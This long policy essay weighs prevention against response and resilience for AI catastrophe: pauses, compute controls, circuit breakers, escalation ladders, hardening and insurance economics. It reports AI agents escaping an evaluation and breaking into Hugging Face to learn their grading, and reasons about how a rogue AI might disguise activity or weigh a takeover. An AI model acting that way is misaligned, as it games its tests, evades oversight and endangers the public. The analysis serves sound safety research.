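The figures Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, come from a worked example. The 75% for racing companies is an input to the model, so only the changes from it are informative.

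Those changes are large. If a rule makes all three companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety but lets them keep racing, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, set at the level best for the three companies jointly, stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. In terms of the product rule, the limit halves c just over four times, while more safety research without a slowdown halves it less than once.

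The common limit is much stricter than "pacing" suggests. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that companies finishing in month 69 put only about 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, instead of 50%. They still finish because their computing power keeps doubling and has grown nearly 3,000-fold by then. The 4.1% is therefore an estimate of what a near-halt in capability research would achieve, combined with almost six years of safety research.

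Slowing the race also takes a rule that binds every company. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving before its rivals but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. If one company adopts the common limit alone, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears. Six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit and no penalties, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

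All these results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and to delay no capability by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so it would have to be halved 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in the fitted scenario, so the work needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. One plan that keeps both promises does the safety research first and then repeats the full-speed development path. If safety research is just productive enough for that plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.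 If it is only half as productive as in the fitted scenario, no plan can keep both promises.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Actual slowdowns have been tiny by comparison. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few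 months apart.

The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its forecasting model and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because research and development continue while the training run is stopped. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true effect is slightly larger. In Gan's racing scenario, a month's delay across the whole industry initially takes about two percentage points off the 75%. A delay of two or three days across the industry would take off about a fifth of a point, and Anthropic is only one company.

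The estimate covers only the delay. Better security would make the model's weights harder for a thief, or the model itself, to copy, whenever the model arrives. Moving 100 people to safety work could also matter more than the days gained, but training has not yet started, so it is too early to know what those people will achieve.

Stronger measures would provide more time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if companies did this throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting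 period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, but they use the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their result does not independently confirm his. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

None of these measures would gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain roughly a year. They expect even that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable regime.

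People who want to slow AI development disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland answers that very small risks require many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an immediate pause on AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

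### How long prevention lasts

The main objection to this strategy is that prevention becomes less effective over time. Once a company has shown that an AI capability is possible, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models the consequences for governments that try to keep dangerous capabilities away from people they don't trust. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of getting it, so as the cost falls, more actors seek it and the authorities have more people to watch and stop. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same, until enforcement costs more than governments can sustain. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of acquisition and provide protection for a limited period. Governments can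 extend that period with forms of enforcement that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors grows.

Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Both would catch up within the 69 months of Gan's common limit. Progress might slow during a pause, because fewer people would be working on AI and they would have less computing power for experiments. AI systems might instead speed it up. If the halving time fell to four months, the project with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in just over a year.

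An agreement between governments has a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause when one is six months ahead. If the trailing country cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. Because both keep adding computing power, it would need less than six after two years. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Matched safety research that both sides can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, no agreement is workable even at the start. These dates rest on assumed payoffs and costs and are not forecasts, but even the longest is less than half of the 69 months. Slowing down alone can also backfire. In the same model, a monthly risk limit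 on the leading country lowers the danger from its own systems but raises the danger for the world, because the rival catches up when both have highly capable models.

Supporters of prevention reply that even temporary protection is worthwhile because it gives time for other work. This reply is strongest for alignment research. Carlsmith thinks controls on computing power could hold for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for such research. At the fitted productivity, 18.9 months would cut the danger at any given capability to slightly less than a quarter, and further if companies moved their idle research computers to safety work. The reply is much weaker for MIRI's own plan, because Carlsmith expects biological methods of raising human intelligence to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a pause is likely to last.

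Even successful alignment research only makes AI safer when developers use it. By the time the controls fail, the people who can build a dangerous system may include some who don't know the methods or don't want to pay for them. Sytsma therefore recommends using the time gained by prevention to build defences further downstream, especially controls on the things someone needs to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models have become common. For a biological weapon, those might be laboratory materials. An equivalent is harder to name for a rogue AI, which mainly needs computers to run on. Some downstream defences, such as protecting power grids and hospitals from intrusion, would still limit what it could do. A planner who defends prevention because it gains time, and who accepts Sytsma's advice on how to use that time, is already moving part of the budget to resilience.

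## The case for putting response and resilience first

Some researchers would focus mainly on downstream defences, like those Sytsma recommends, from the start. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually because people and organisations are slow to change how they work.

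### Many defences instead of one chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable, but they think the danger comes when capable systems also gain power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could stop a superintelligence from gaining power, so they don't want anyone to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can use access controls, monitoring and better-protected infrastructure to limit what AI systems can do, whatever goals the systems have.

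Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse suspicious requests achieves little. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences like these to protect against AI systems with harmful goals as well as human criminals.

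They reject most forms of nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can control enriched uranium because it is hard to make and hard to do without. AI has no such physical chokepoint, and they think adversaries can match the leading models within months. A policy that relies on a single chokepoint fails completely when somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one, and a country that has neglected its other defences then suffers more. Governments that try to keep restricting access will need ever more control over what companies and researchers may publish.

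If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such restrictions could also make it more dangerous. With only a few models in use, a flaw in one affects everything built on it, and only staff at a few companies have the access needed for safety research.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject dividing a budget according to s, the probability that an escape is slow. They think nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to use instead. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Early-warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government meet that standard.

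Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these programs and fixed many flaws before attackers could exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to take down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing models before release can give defenders time to prepare. They also call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

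### How far the argument reaches a rogue AI

Most of this argument concerns criminals who misuse AI and companies that use it carelessly, and part of it doesn't apply to a rogue AI. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on AI companies burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm. That is a fair objection in the case of phishing, but a company is responsible when its own system escapes.

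The precedent from computer security is also weaker for rogue AI. A hospital's security team can use a model as good as the one a criminal uses. But if the rogue AI is the strongest model in existence, the team has to rely on a weaker one or trust a copy of the system it is fighting. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable systems could oversee more capable ones, but this oversight gets harder as the gap in capability grows.

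Some of their proposals might help a rogue AI. They favour open models and competition among developers, but acknowledge that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so this part of the programme does badly on their own test, which is that a policy should do no harm if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

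Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI with the wrong goals causes a disaster, is a speculative risk that may be zero. They expect that a system that misread its instructions dangerously would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. Such failures wouldn't reveal a system that deliberately behaves well until it has power. They treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect it.

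In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. But they think the incident supports their expectation that trouble will become visible early, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

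They mainly recommend more work on AI control, meaning methods that restrict and monitor AI agents even if the agents' goals are wrong. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. Control inside a company is a form of prevention because it lowers the chance of an escape. The best-known advocates of resilience have therefore responded to real escapes partly by asking for more prevention, though of a very different kind from the halt MIRI wants.

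Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now favour something close to a mixture of prevention and response. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call for a broad portfolio of defences in which resilience, currently the most neglected, becomes central. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan writes that the "normal technology" framework holds unless there is a sudden break with past trends, for example because AI starts to improve itself. That exception is close to what supporters of prevention fear most.

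People can reject the view that AI is merely a new tool and still want strong defences. The essay *ai is not normal technology* calls that view "deeply wrong" but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct, because it would be too dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up.

### Turning impossible cases into costly ones

Gruetzemacher's argument is about rogue AI from the start, including superintelligent systems. His main aim is to turn impossible scenarios into extremely costly ones.

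He argues that defenders can do this without outsmarting a superintelligence if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that no system can get around. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission that the hardware checks. Power stations could have shutdown controls that work only by hand, and restarting a station could require two people with physical credentials. An AI that can't break such protections has to try something less certain, such as persuading an employee to help, and each attempt might fail or expose it.

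In the worked example, this kind of hardening raises s. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the remaining risk under the best split for each value falls from 0.50 to 0.41, so a planner with 10 units could put up to about 2.8 of them into hardening and still end up with less risk than without it. But hardening helps only if the planner also builds response capacity, because in this example a slow escape does as much harm as a fast one if nobody is ready to respond.

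A second kind of resilience makes containment easier to survive. If a country has food reserves, medicines and backup power, its leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidents and to adversaries for cases where people can still regain control. Circuit breakers suit accidents because they act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading during sharp falls, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings exceed safe limits. A breaker should also fail safe, so that disabling it cuts the connection.

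Gruetzemacher proposes responding to an adversary with a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Each step needs approval from a higher authority than the last and stays in force until the defenders have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
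| 0: affects at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using another AI against it |
| 1: seriously restricts infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up a national network | Cutting networks and access to computing power, with help from other countries |
| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutting down electricity and factories |

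The defenders should use a class of measures only when the incident would do at least about as much damage as the measures would. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable at that level, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

He also describes four kinds of adversary, based on how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. Two of them are the "self-exfiltration window" and the "ARA swarm". The worst is a system that is both capable and embedded, and the mildest is a "nuisance rogue", which resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access that would make it hard to contain.

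The scheme depends on telling accidents from adversaries early. Gruetzemacher acknowledges leaving detection and verification to future work, which is a serious gap. A rogue AI has a reason to make its activity look like an ordinary malfunction, because operators would then trip a breaker, find nothing and switch everything back on.

### Would visible readiness deter a rogue AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that strong defences could also discourage a system from trying to take over, because it would be less certain of success. This works only if the system believes that people would use the harsher measures. A government's threat to switch off the electricity is hardly credible if millions of its citizens would starve, so the threat depends on resilience.

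Deterrence depends partly on how much a system values continued obedience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued obedience at 30. It will try if it thinks the chance of success is above 30%, so hardening that lowers its estimate from 50% to 20% deters it. But if the system expects its developers to replace it next week, it might value obedience at only 5, and then even a 20% chance is worth taking. Gruetzemacher himself notes that systems may take significant risks if they know they will soon be replaced.

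A deterred system also keeps its goals, so it may wait until it is more capable. Publishing the defences makes them credible but helps the system plan around them. Delaying the system is still valuable if developers use the time to discover its goals, though they are less likely to discover them the better the system hides them.

If deterrence works at all, response capacity also helps with prevention. It lowers c in the product rule as well as g, which is the opposite of crowding out. Nobody has shown that this deterrent effect exists, so a planner shouldn't rely on it when dividing a budget.

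### Can hardening keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory suggests that defenders may fall behind. They argue that AI changes the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt it, but they point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to catch up. A hospital may need years to replace its old computers, while the models available to attackers improve every few months. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, and called for urgent action.

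One reply is that temporary restrictions on access can give slow organisations time to catch up. That makes prevention and resilience complementary, which weakens the case for putting either first.

Gruetzemacher's reply is stronger, because some defences don't have to keep up. A switch that works only by hand is as hard for next year's model to reach as for this year's. A cryptographic check stays secure if its mathematics is sound and engineers built it correctly. But the defences have to cover everything, since one forgotten remote connection to a power station can defeat the whole design. Gruetzemacher says experts would have to draw up an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible and continually revise it, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage this. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless most countries adopted them, because a rogue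 AI could move to whichever country had done the least.

Hardening therefore looks more promising for a short list of critical facilities than for society as a whole. Installing manual controls in every power station would be a large project, but it could be finished, unlike the work of protecting every school, clinic and small business from a system better than any human hacker.

### Is being easy to pass a reason to choose a measure?

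Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike a pause in AI development. The claim is most convincing for circuit breakers, which resemble safety devices many industries already have. He describes preparations for escalation as politically difficult, because they need the kind of authorisation governments reserve for national security. A response to a rogue AI would need those preparations, so the easy part of his programme mainly addresses accidents.

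Kapoor and Narayanan take almost the opposite view of the politics. They think restrictions on AI companies tempt governments because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Both views can be right, because a pause provokes opposition, while a resilience programme can win everyone's approval and still never be carried out because nobody is in charge of it. Gruetzemacher's own example of food supplies illustrates this lack of action, since he finds that no state has acted on the research.

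Even when a measure is easy to pass, that is only part of the case for it. Suppose one proposal has an 80% chance of becoming law and would remove 1% of the risk, while another has a 5% chance and would remove 30%. The first removes 0.8% of the risk on average and the second 1.5%, so a campaigner who can support only one should choose the second. Gruetzemacher could answer that an easy measure takes up less political attention, which is scarce, and can begin protecting people while the harder campaign continues. That is a good reason to pursue easy measures early, but it doesn't justify giving them most of the budget unless they also remove a lot of risk for their cost.

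### Resilience as an advantage over other countries

Jackson argues that if accidents involving AI become normal, the countries that handle them best will gain the most from the technology. This case for resilience holds even if no AI goes rogue. He accepts that there may be a sprint to build advanced AI but compares what follows to a marathon, in which countries accumulate benefits year after year and lose some of them to accidents, misuse and social disruption.

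Jackson describes four futures, all with large benefits from AI but with different levels of harm. In the mildest, accidents are small and mostly affect the firms that cause them. In the second, accidents cancel out most of the benefits. In the third, frequent accidents spread between industries and perhaps countries, and the harm slightly exceeds the benefits. In the fourth, the harm is close to catastrophic, though short of global destruction or human extinction.

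To show how resilience could matter, Jackson supposes that the runner-up in the sprint gets the technology later than the winner but has 5% lower accident costs. In the table, which adds invented figures, both countries gain benefits of 100 a year once they have the technology, and the runner-up gets it two years after the winner.

| Future | Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up is ahead in total |
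|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| Small net benefit | 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 4 years |
| Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |
| Large net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start, but both lose |

A small advantage in resilience is decisive only when the harm from accidents nearly equals the benefits. If accidents do little harm, the winner's head start lasts for generations. If they are ruinous, a country needs to reduce the harm it suffers by far more than 5%.

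The example also assumes that losses from accidents stay constant, so the winner never learns from its accidents. Allowing for learning would help the winner. The example also assumes that the runner-up suffers no losses until it has the technology, although Jackson expects accidents to spread across borders in the worse futures. Accounting for that spread would hurt the runner-up, but it would also give every country, including those that never build advanced AI, a reason to invest in resilience.

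Jackson thus offers governments a selfish motive to pay for resilience, which usually gets too little investment. The problem remains within a country, because a firm gains little from protecting itself if its suppliers and customers don't protect themselves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that companies would neglect security for this reason. Jackson suggests that firms could work together to solve this, or that regional or national governments could take the lead.

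His argument is little help in deciding how to split a budget for rogue AI. He sets aside the most extreme scenarios and writes that his choice is not an argument against prevention. Some of his recommendations are themselves preventive, such as limiting what AI agents have permission to do. Others would also help in a slow escape. For example, he wants data centres to be able to shut down one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off all their other customers, which is difficult today because operators can't easily tell one customer's activity from another's.

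Another advantage of resilience, according to Jackson, is that it would support a country's race towards more capable AI. People who want to slow that race have reason to worry that response capacity will be used to justify it.

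## The case for funding both, with response as insurance

Someone who strongly supports prevention can still want a way to respond, just as the owner of a well-wired house can still want fire insurance. Good wiring makes a fire less likely but sometimes fails, so the owner pays a premium every year and hopes never to claim. On this view, response capacity is insurance in case prevention fails, and going years without using it doesn't show that the money was wasted.

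### Three plans that mix prevention and response

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government build three capacities: situational awareness (knowing what new models can do), policy agility (being able to change the rules quickly), and incident response (containing the damage from an incident and learning from it). It includes incident response because even a government with good information and fast procedures may be surprised.

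Loss of control is only one of their concerns, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also recommend fairly light preventive measures, namely testing, information-sharing and protection for whistleblowers. They think that halting development in 2023, as many technologists then proposed, would have deprived the United States of important breakthroughs. People who want a halt would say that this plan prepares for a disaster but does too little to prevent one.

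Egan and colleagues also want to protect the AI industry from the public's reaction to an accident. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, where the reactor's containment worked as designed, but after that accident and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. A competent response to an AI accident might prevent a similar halt, though someone who would welcome a long pause in AI development would see no benefit in that.

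Their only detailed budget is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models. They would give it $59.2 million a year, enough for 100 staff, compared with $10–20 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The proposed budget equals about 0.05% of American private investment in AI in 2024. They don't estimate the cost of the exercises, plans and review board they also recommend, so they argue for funding both without working out how to divide the money.

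Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, argue that we can't rely on prevention forever. They expect economic and military pressure to give capable AI systems ever wider access to important infrastructure. They say this would put society in a "state of vulnerability", in which misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction could be enough for a system to cause loss of control. Solving alignment therefore wouldn't remove the danger. They want testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

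In an invented example where the chance of an escape is 2% every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 64%. If a response contains nine escapes out of ten, the chance of at least one uncontained escape in that time falls to just under 10%. But better prevention that cut the yearly chance of an escape from 2% to 0.2% would have the same effect. A danger that never goes away is therefore a reason to keep funding safeguards, but not a reason to favour one kind over the other.

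Most of the practical advice from Stix and colleagues is preventive. They recommend restricting where AI systems are used, what tools they have and what they may do with them. For example, an agent that summarises documents doesn't need to be able to open cloud accounts. They acknowledge that such limits make AI less useful and that a more advanced system might persuade people to lift them.

The third plan is for China, where the national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest measures for all four, including cutting off a rogue system's access to hardware and investigating failures without assigning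 blame. But they mainly propose requiring developers to commit to specific safeguards before their models become dangerously capable. They write that they are more interested in "fire-resistant building codes" than in fire escapes, and their main proposal belongs to the prevention and early warning phases.

### Measures that help with or without a response window

A mix is easiest to defend when the same measure helps in both fast and slow scenarios, as incident reporting does. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity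 breaches.

None of these deadlines would help against the fast escape described earlier, which nobody could reverse after six hours. But other developers could learn from reports of earlier near misses that their own systems share a flaw, and fixing it would make the next escape less likely. In a slow scenario, a report also starts the response, so a developer that took the full 72 hours to file one would use up three of the defenders' 21 days.

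Securing model weights lowers the chance of both kinds of escape, and after a slow escape it may stop the rogue system from stealing a stronger model. It doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

Knowing the locations of large computing clusters also helps with both prevention and response. The United States could gather much of this information without other countries' help, since Egan and colleagues report that it has 74.4% of the world's computing power. Private companies own almost 94% of that share, so the government would need their cooperation. A register of large clusters would miss copies of a rogue AI running on home computers.

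Other measures help only if there is time to use them. Egan and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through a simulated incident. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two on AI in 2024 and used them to write a guide to sharing information. Such practice could save days during a slow escape but would not help during a fast one.

Investigations after an incident can help prevent the next one, if they are quick. An AI investigation that took a year would often cover models that developers had already replaced. The US Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on a 2023 breach at Microsoft almost a year after the event, and it had completed only three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence.

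| Measure | If there is no time to respond | If there is time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Helps developers fix shared flaws before an escape | Also starts the response |
| Securing model weights | Makes escape and theft harder | Also protects stronger models from the rogue system |
| Locating large computing clusters | Helps enforce limits on training | Also shows where copies may be running |
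| Restricting AI agents' permissions | Closes some routes of escape | Also limits what a misbehaving agent can reach |
| Exercises and contact lists | No help | Speeds up decisions |
| Powers to suspend cloud accounts | No help | Removes copies |

A measure that helps in only one scenario can be a better buy than one that helps in both. Suppose that one measure makes every escape 20% less likely, and that another, at the same price, halves the danger from slow escapes only. The first removes 20% of the risk regardless of how many escapes would be slow. The second removes 10% if a fifth of escapes would be slow, and 40% if four fifths would be. A planner who thinks that more than 40% of escapes would be slow should buy the second measure first.

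### What 24 experts expected to work

A measure also has to be adopted. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of law and policy that might encourage developers to make a catastrophe less likely.

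The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts weren't very optimistic about any of the 11 categories. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and had become more sceptical about feasibility by the end. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

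The study covers only ways of lowering the probability of a catastrophe, so it can't show whether the experts would have preferred to spend on response. A low rating also doesn't mean that a measure wouldn't work, because the experts judged feasibility as well as desirability. An expert could think that mandatory audits would prevent disasters but that Congress will never require them. A funder who campaigns for audits would be spending money partly to make them more politically feasible.

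Voluntary standards have the opposite problem, because companies can abandon them as easily as they adopt them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight have not, according to Zhang and colleagues. California and New York have since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. This fits Romanosky and colleagues' advice to focus on what can be done without the federal government, although the experts rated this kind of mandatory rule poorly.

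### Buying slow-to-build capacity first

A planner who expects to learn more can leave part of the split between prevention and response undecided for now. They would fund the things that are cheap but slow to build early, and decide in advance what evidence would justify spending the rest.

Egan and colleagues write that American regulations typically take two to three years to complete. The Trump administration took 180 days to produce its 2025 AI Action Plan, and in that time the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled.

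Suppose, with invented figures, that drafting and passing an emergency powers law costs $5 million and takes three years, while a response unit costs $500 million a year and takes six months to set up. A planner who is unsure whether there would be time to respond can start on the law now and postpone the unit. If the evidence later favours response, the unit can be working six months later, with the law in place or well advanced. If it doesn't, the planner has lost $5 million.

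Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economics of reducing risk by Courbage, Rey and Treich, illustrates it with an irreversible project. The project pays 1 immediately and later either gains or loses 3, with equal probability. Starting now is worth 1 on average. Waiting until the outcome is known gives up the immediate 1 but avoids the possible loss of 3, which makes it worth 1.5 on average. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in this sense, and so is failing to start on a law that takes three years, because the lost time can't be recovered.

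However, expecting to learn more later doesn't always favour caution. Courbage and colleagues describe a climate policy model in which people who expect better information later may emit more now, because they can adjust afterwards. Developers could reason the same way about building more capable AI models. That reasoning fails if a mistake can't be corrected, and whether it could be is disputed.

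Egan and colleagues propose that companies continue to share information voluntarily while the government prepares a plan to compel disclosure if that stops working. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Its main powers lapsed in September 2025 and Congress had not renewed them by November, so part of the fallback was missing at that point.

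Even cheap response capacity needs regular maintenance. The US government's plan for major cyber incidents, first published in 2016, went eight years without substantial revision. Response capacity is like insurance in this respect, because the protection ends when people stop paying for it.

Deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan is harder. Zhang and colleagues discuss "if-then commitments", which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the rule. A government could set a similar rule for its budget, moving money to response if outsiders repeatedly found escaped agents and removed them within weeks, and to prevention if investigators discovered one that had gone undetected for months.

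Such a rule works only if the evidence arrives before the disaster, which it won't if the first serious escape is fast and silent. Staging therefore suits people who expect weaker systems to fail visibly first. Whoever adopts the rule must also keep to it when doing so becomes difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A rule written into law would be harder to drop, though legislators could still repeal it.

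### Self-protection and self-insurance

People who dislike risk will pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If response is a form of insurance, a cautious government should spend more on it than average losses alone would justify. Economists have studied when this reasoning holds.

The argument for funding both begins with a distinction that Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew in 1972. Self-protection, such as a stronger lock, makes a loss less likely, while self-insurance, such as a sprinkler, makes it smaller. Good brakes do both, because they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

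Suppose a person has wealth w and may suffer a loss L with probability p. The function u gives the utility of having a certain amount of money. If the person spends y on self-insurance, expected utility is

p × u(w − L(y) − y) + (1 − p) × u(w − y)

If the person instead spends x on self-protection, it is

p(x) × u(w − L − x) + (1 − p(x)) × u(w − x)

Self-insurance costs money if nothing goes wrong and leaves the person better off if something does. Self-protection costs money either way, and it makes the worst outcome worse because someone who buys it and is still unlucky loses both L and x.

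Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that more risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance, but may choose more or less self-protection. In the table's invented example, a person has 100 and a 50% chance of losing 80. The last column gives the certain sum that would be just as good for someone with logarithmic utility, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion.

| Choice | Chance of loss | Left after a loss | Left if there is no loss | Average | Equivalent certain sum |
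|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 50% | 20 | 100 | 60 | 44.7 |
| Spend 10 on self-insurance, which cuts the loss to 60 | 50% | 30 | 90 | 60 | 52.0 |
| Spend 10 on self-protection, which cuts the chance | 37.5% | 10 | 90 | 60 | 39.5 |

The average is 60 in every row, so a person indifferent to risk would have no preference, but the risk-averse person buys the self-insurance and refuses the self-protection.

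This result changes when the loss is less likely. If its probability starts at 20% and spending the same 10 reduces it to 7.5%, the equivalent certain sum rises from 72.5 to 76.3, and the risk-averse person buys the self-protection. Courbage and colleagues report that for one simple type of utility function, more risk-averse people choose more self-protection when the probability of loss is below one half and less when it is above. In more general models, the threshold depends on the person's preferences. For someone who thinks a disaster is possible but unlikely, disliking risk can therefore be a reason to spend more on prevention as well as on response.

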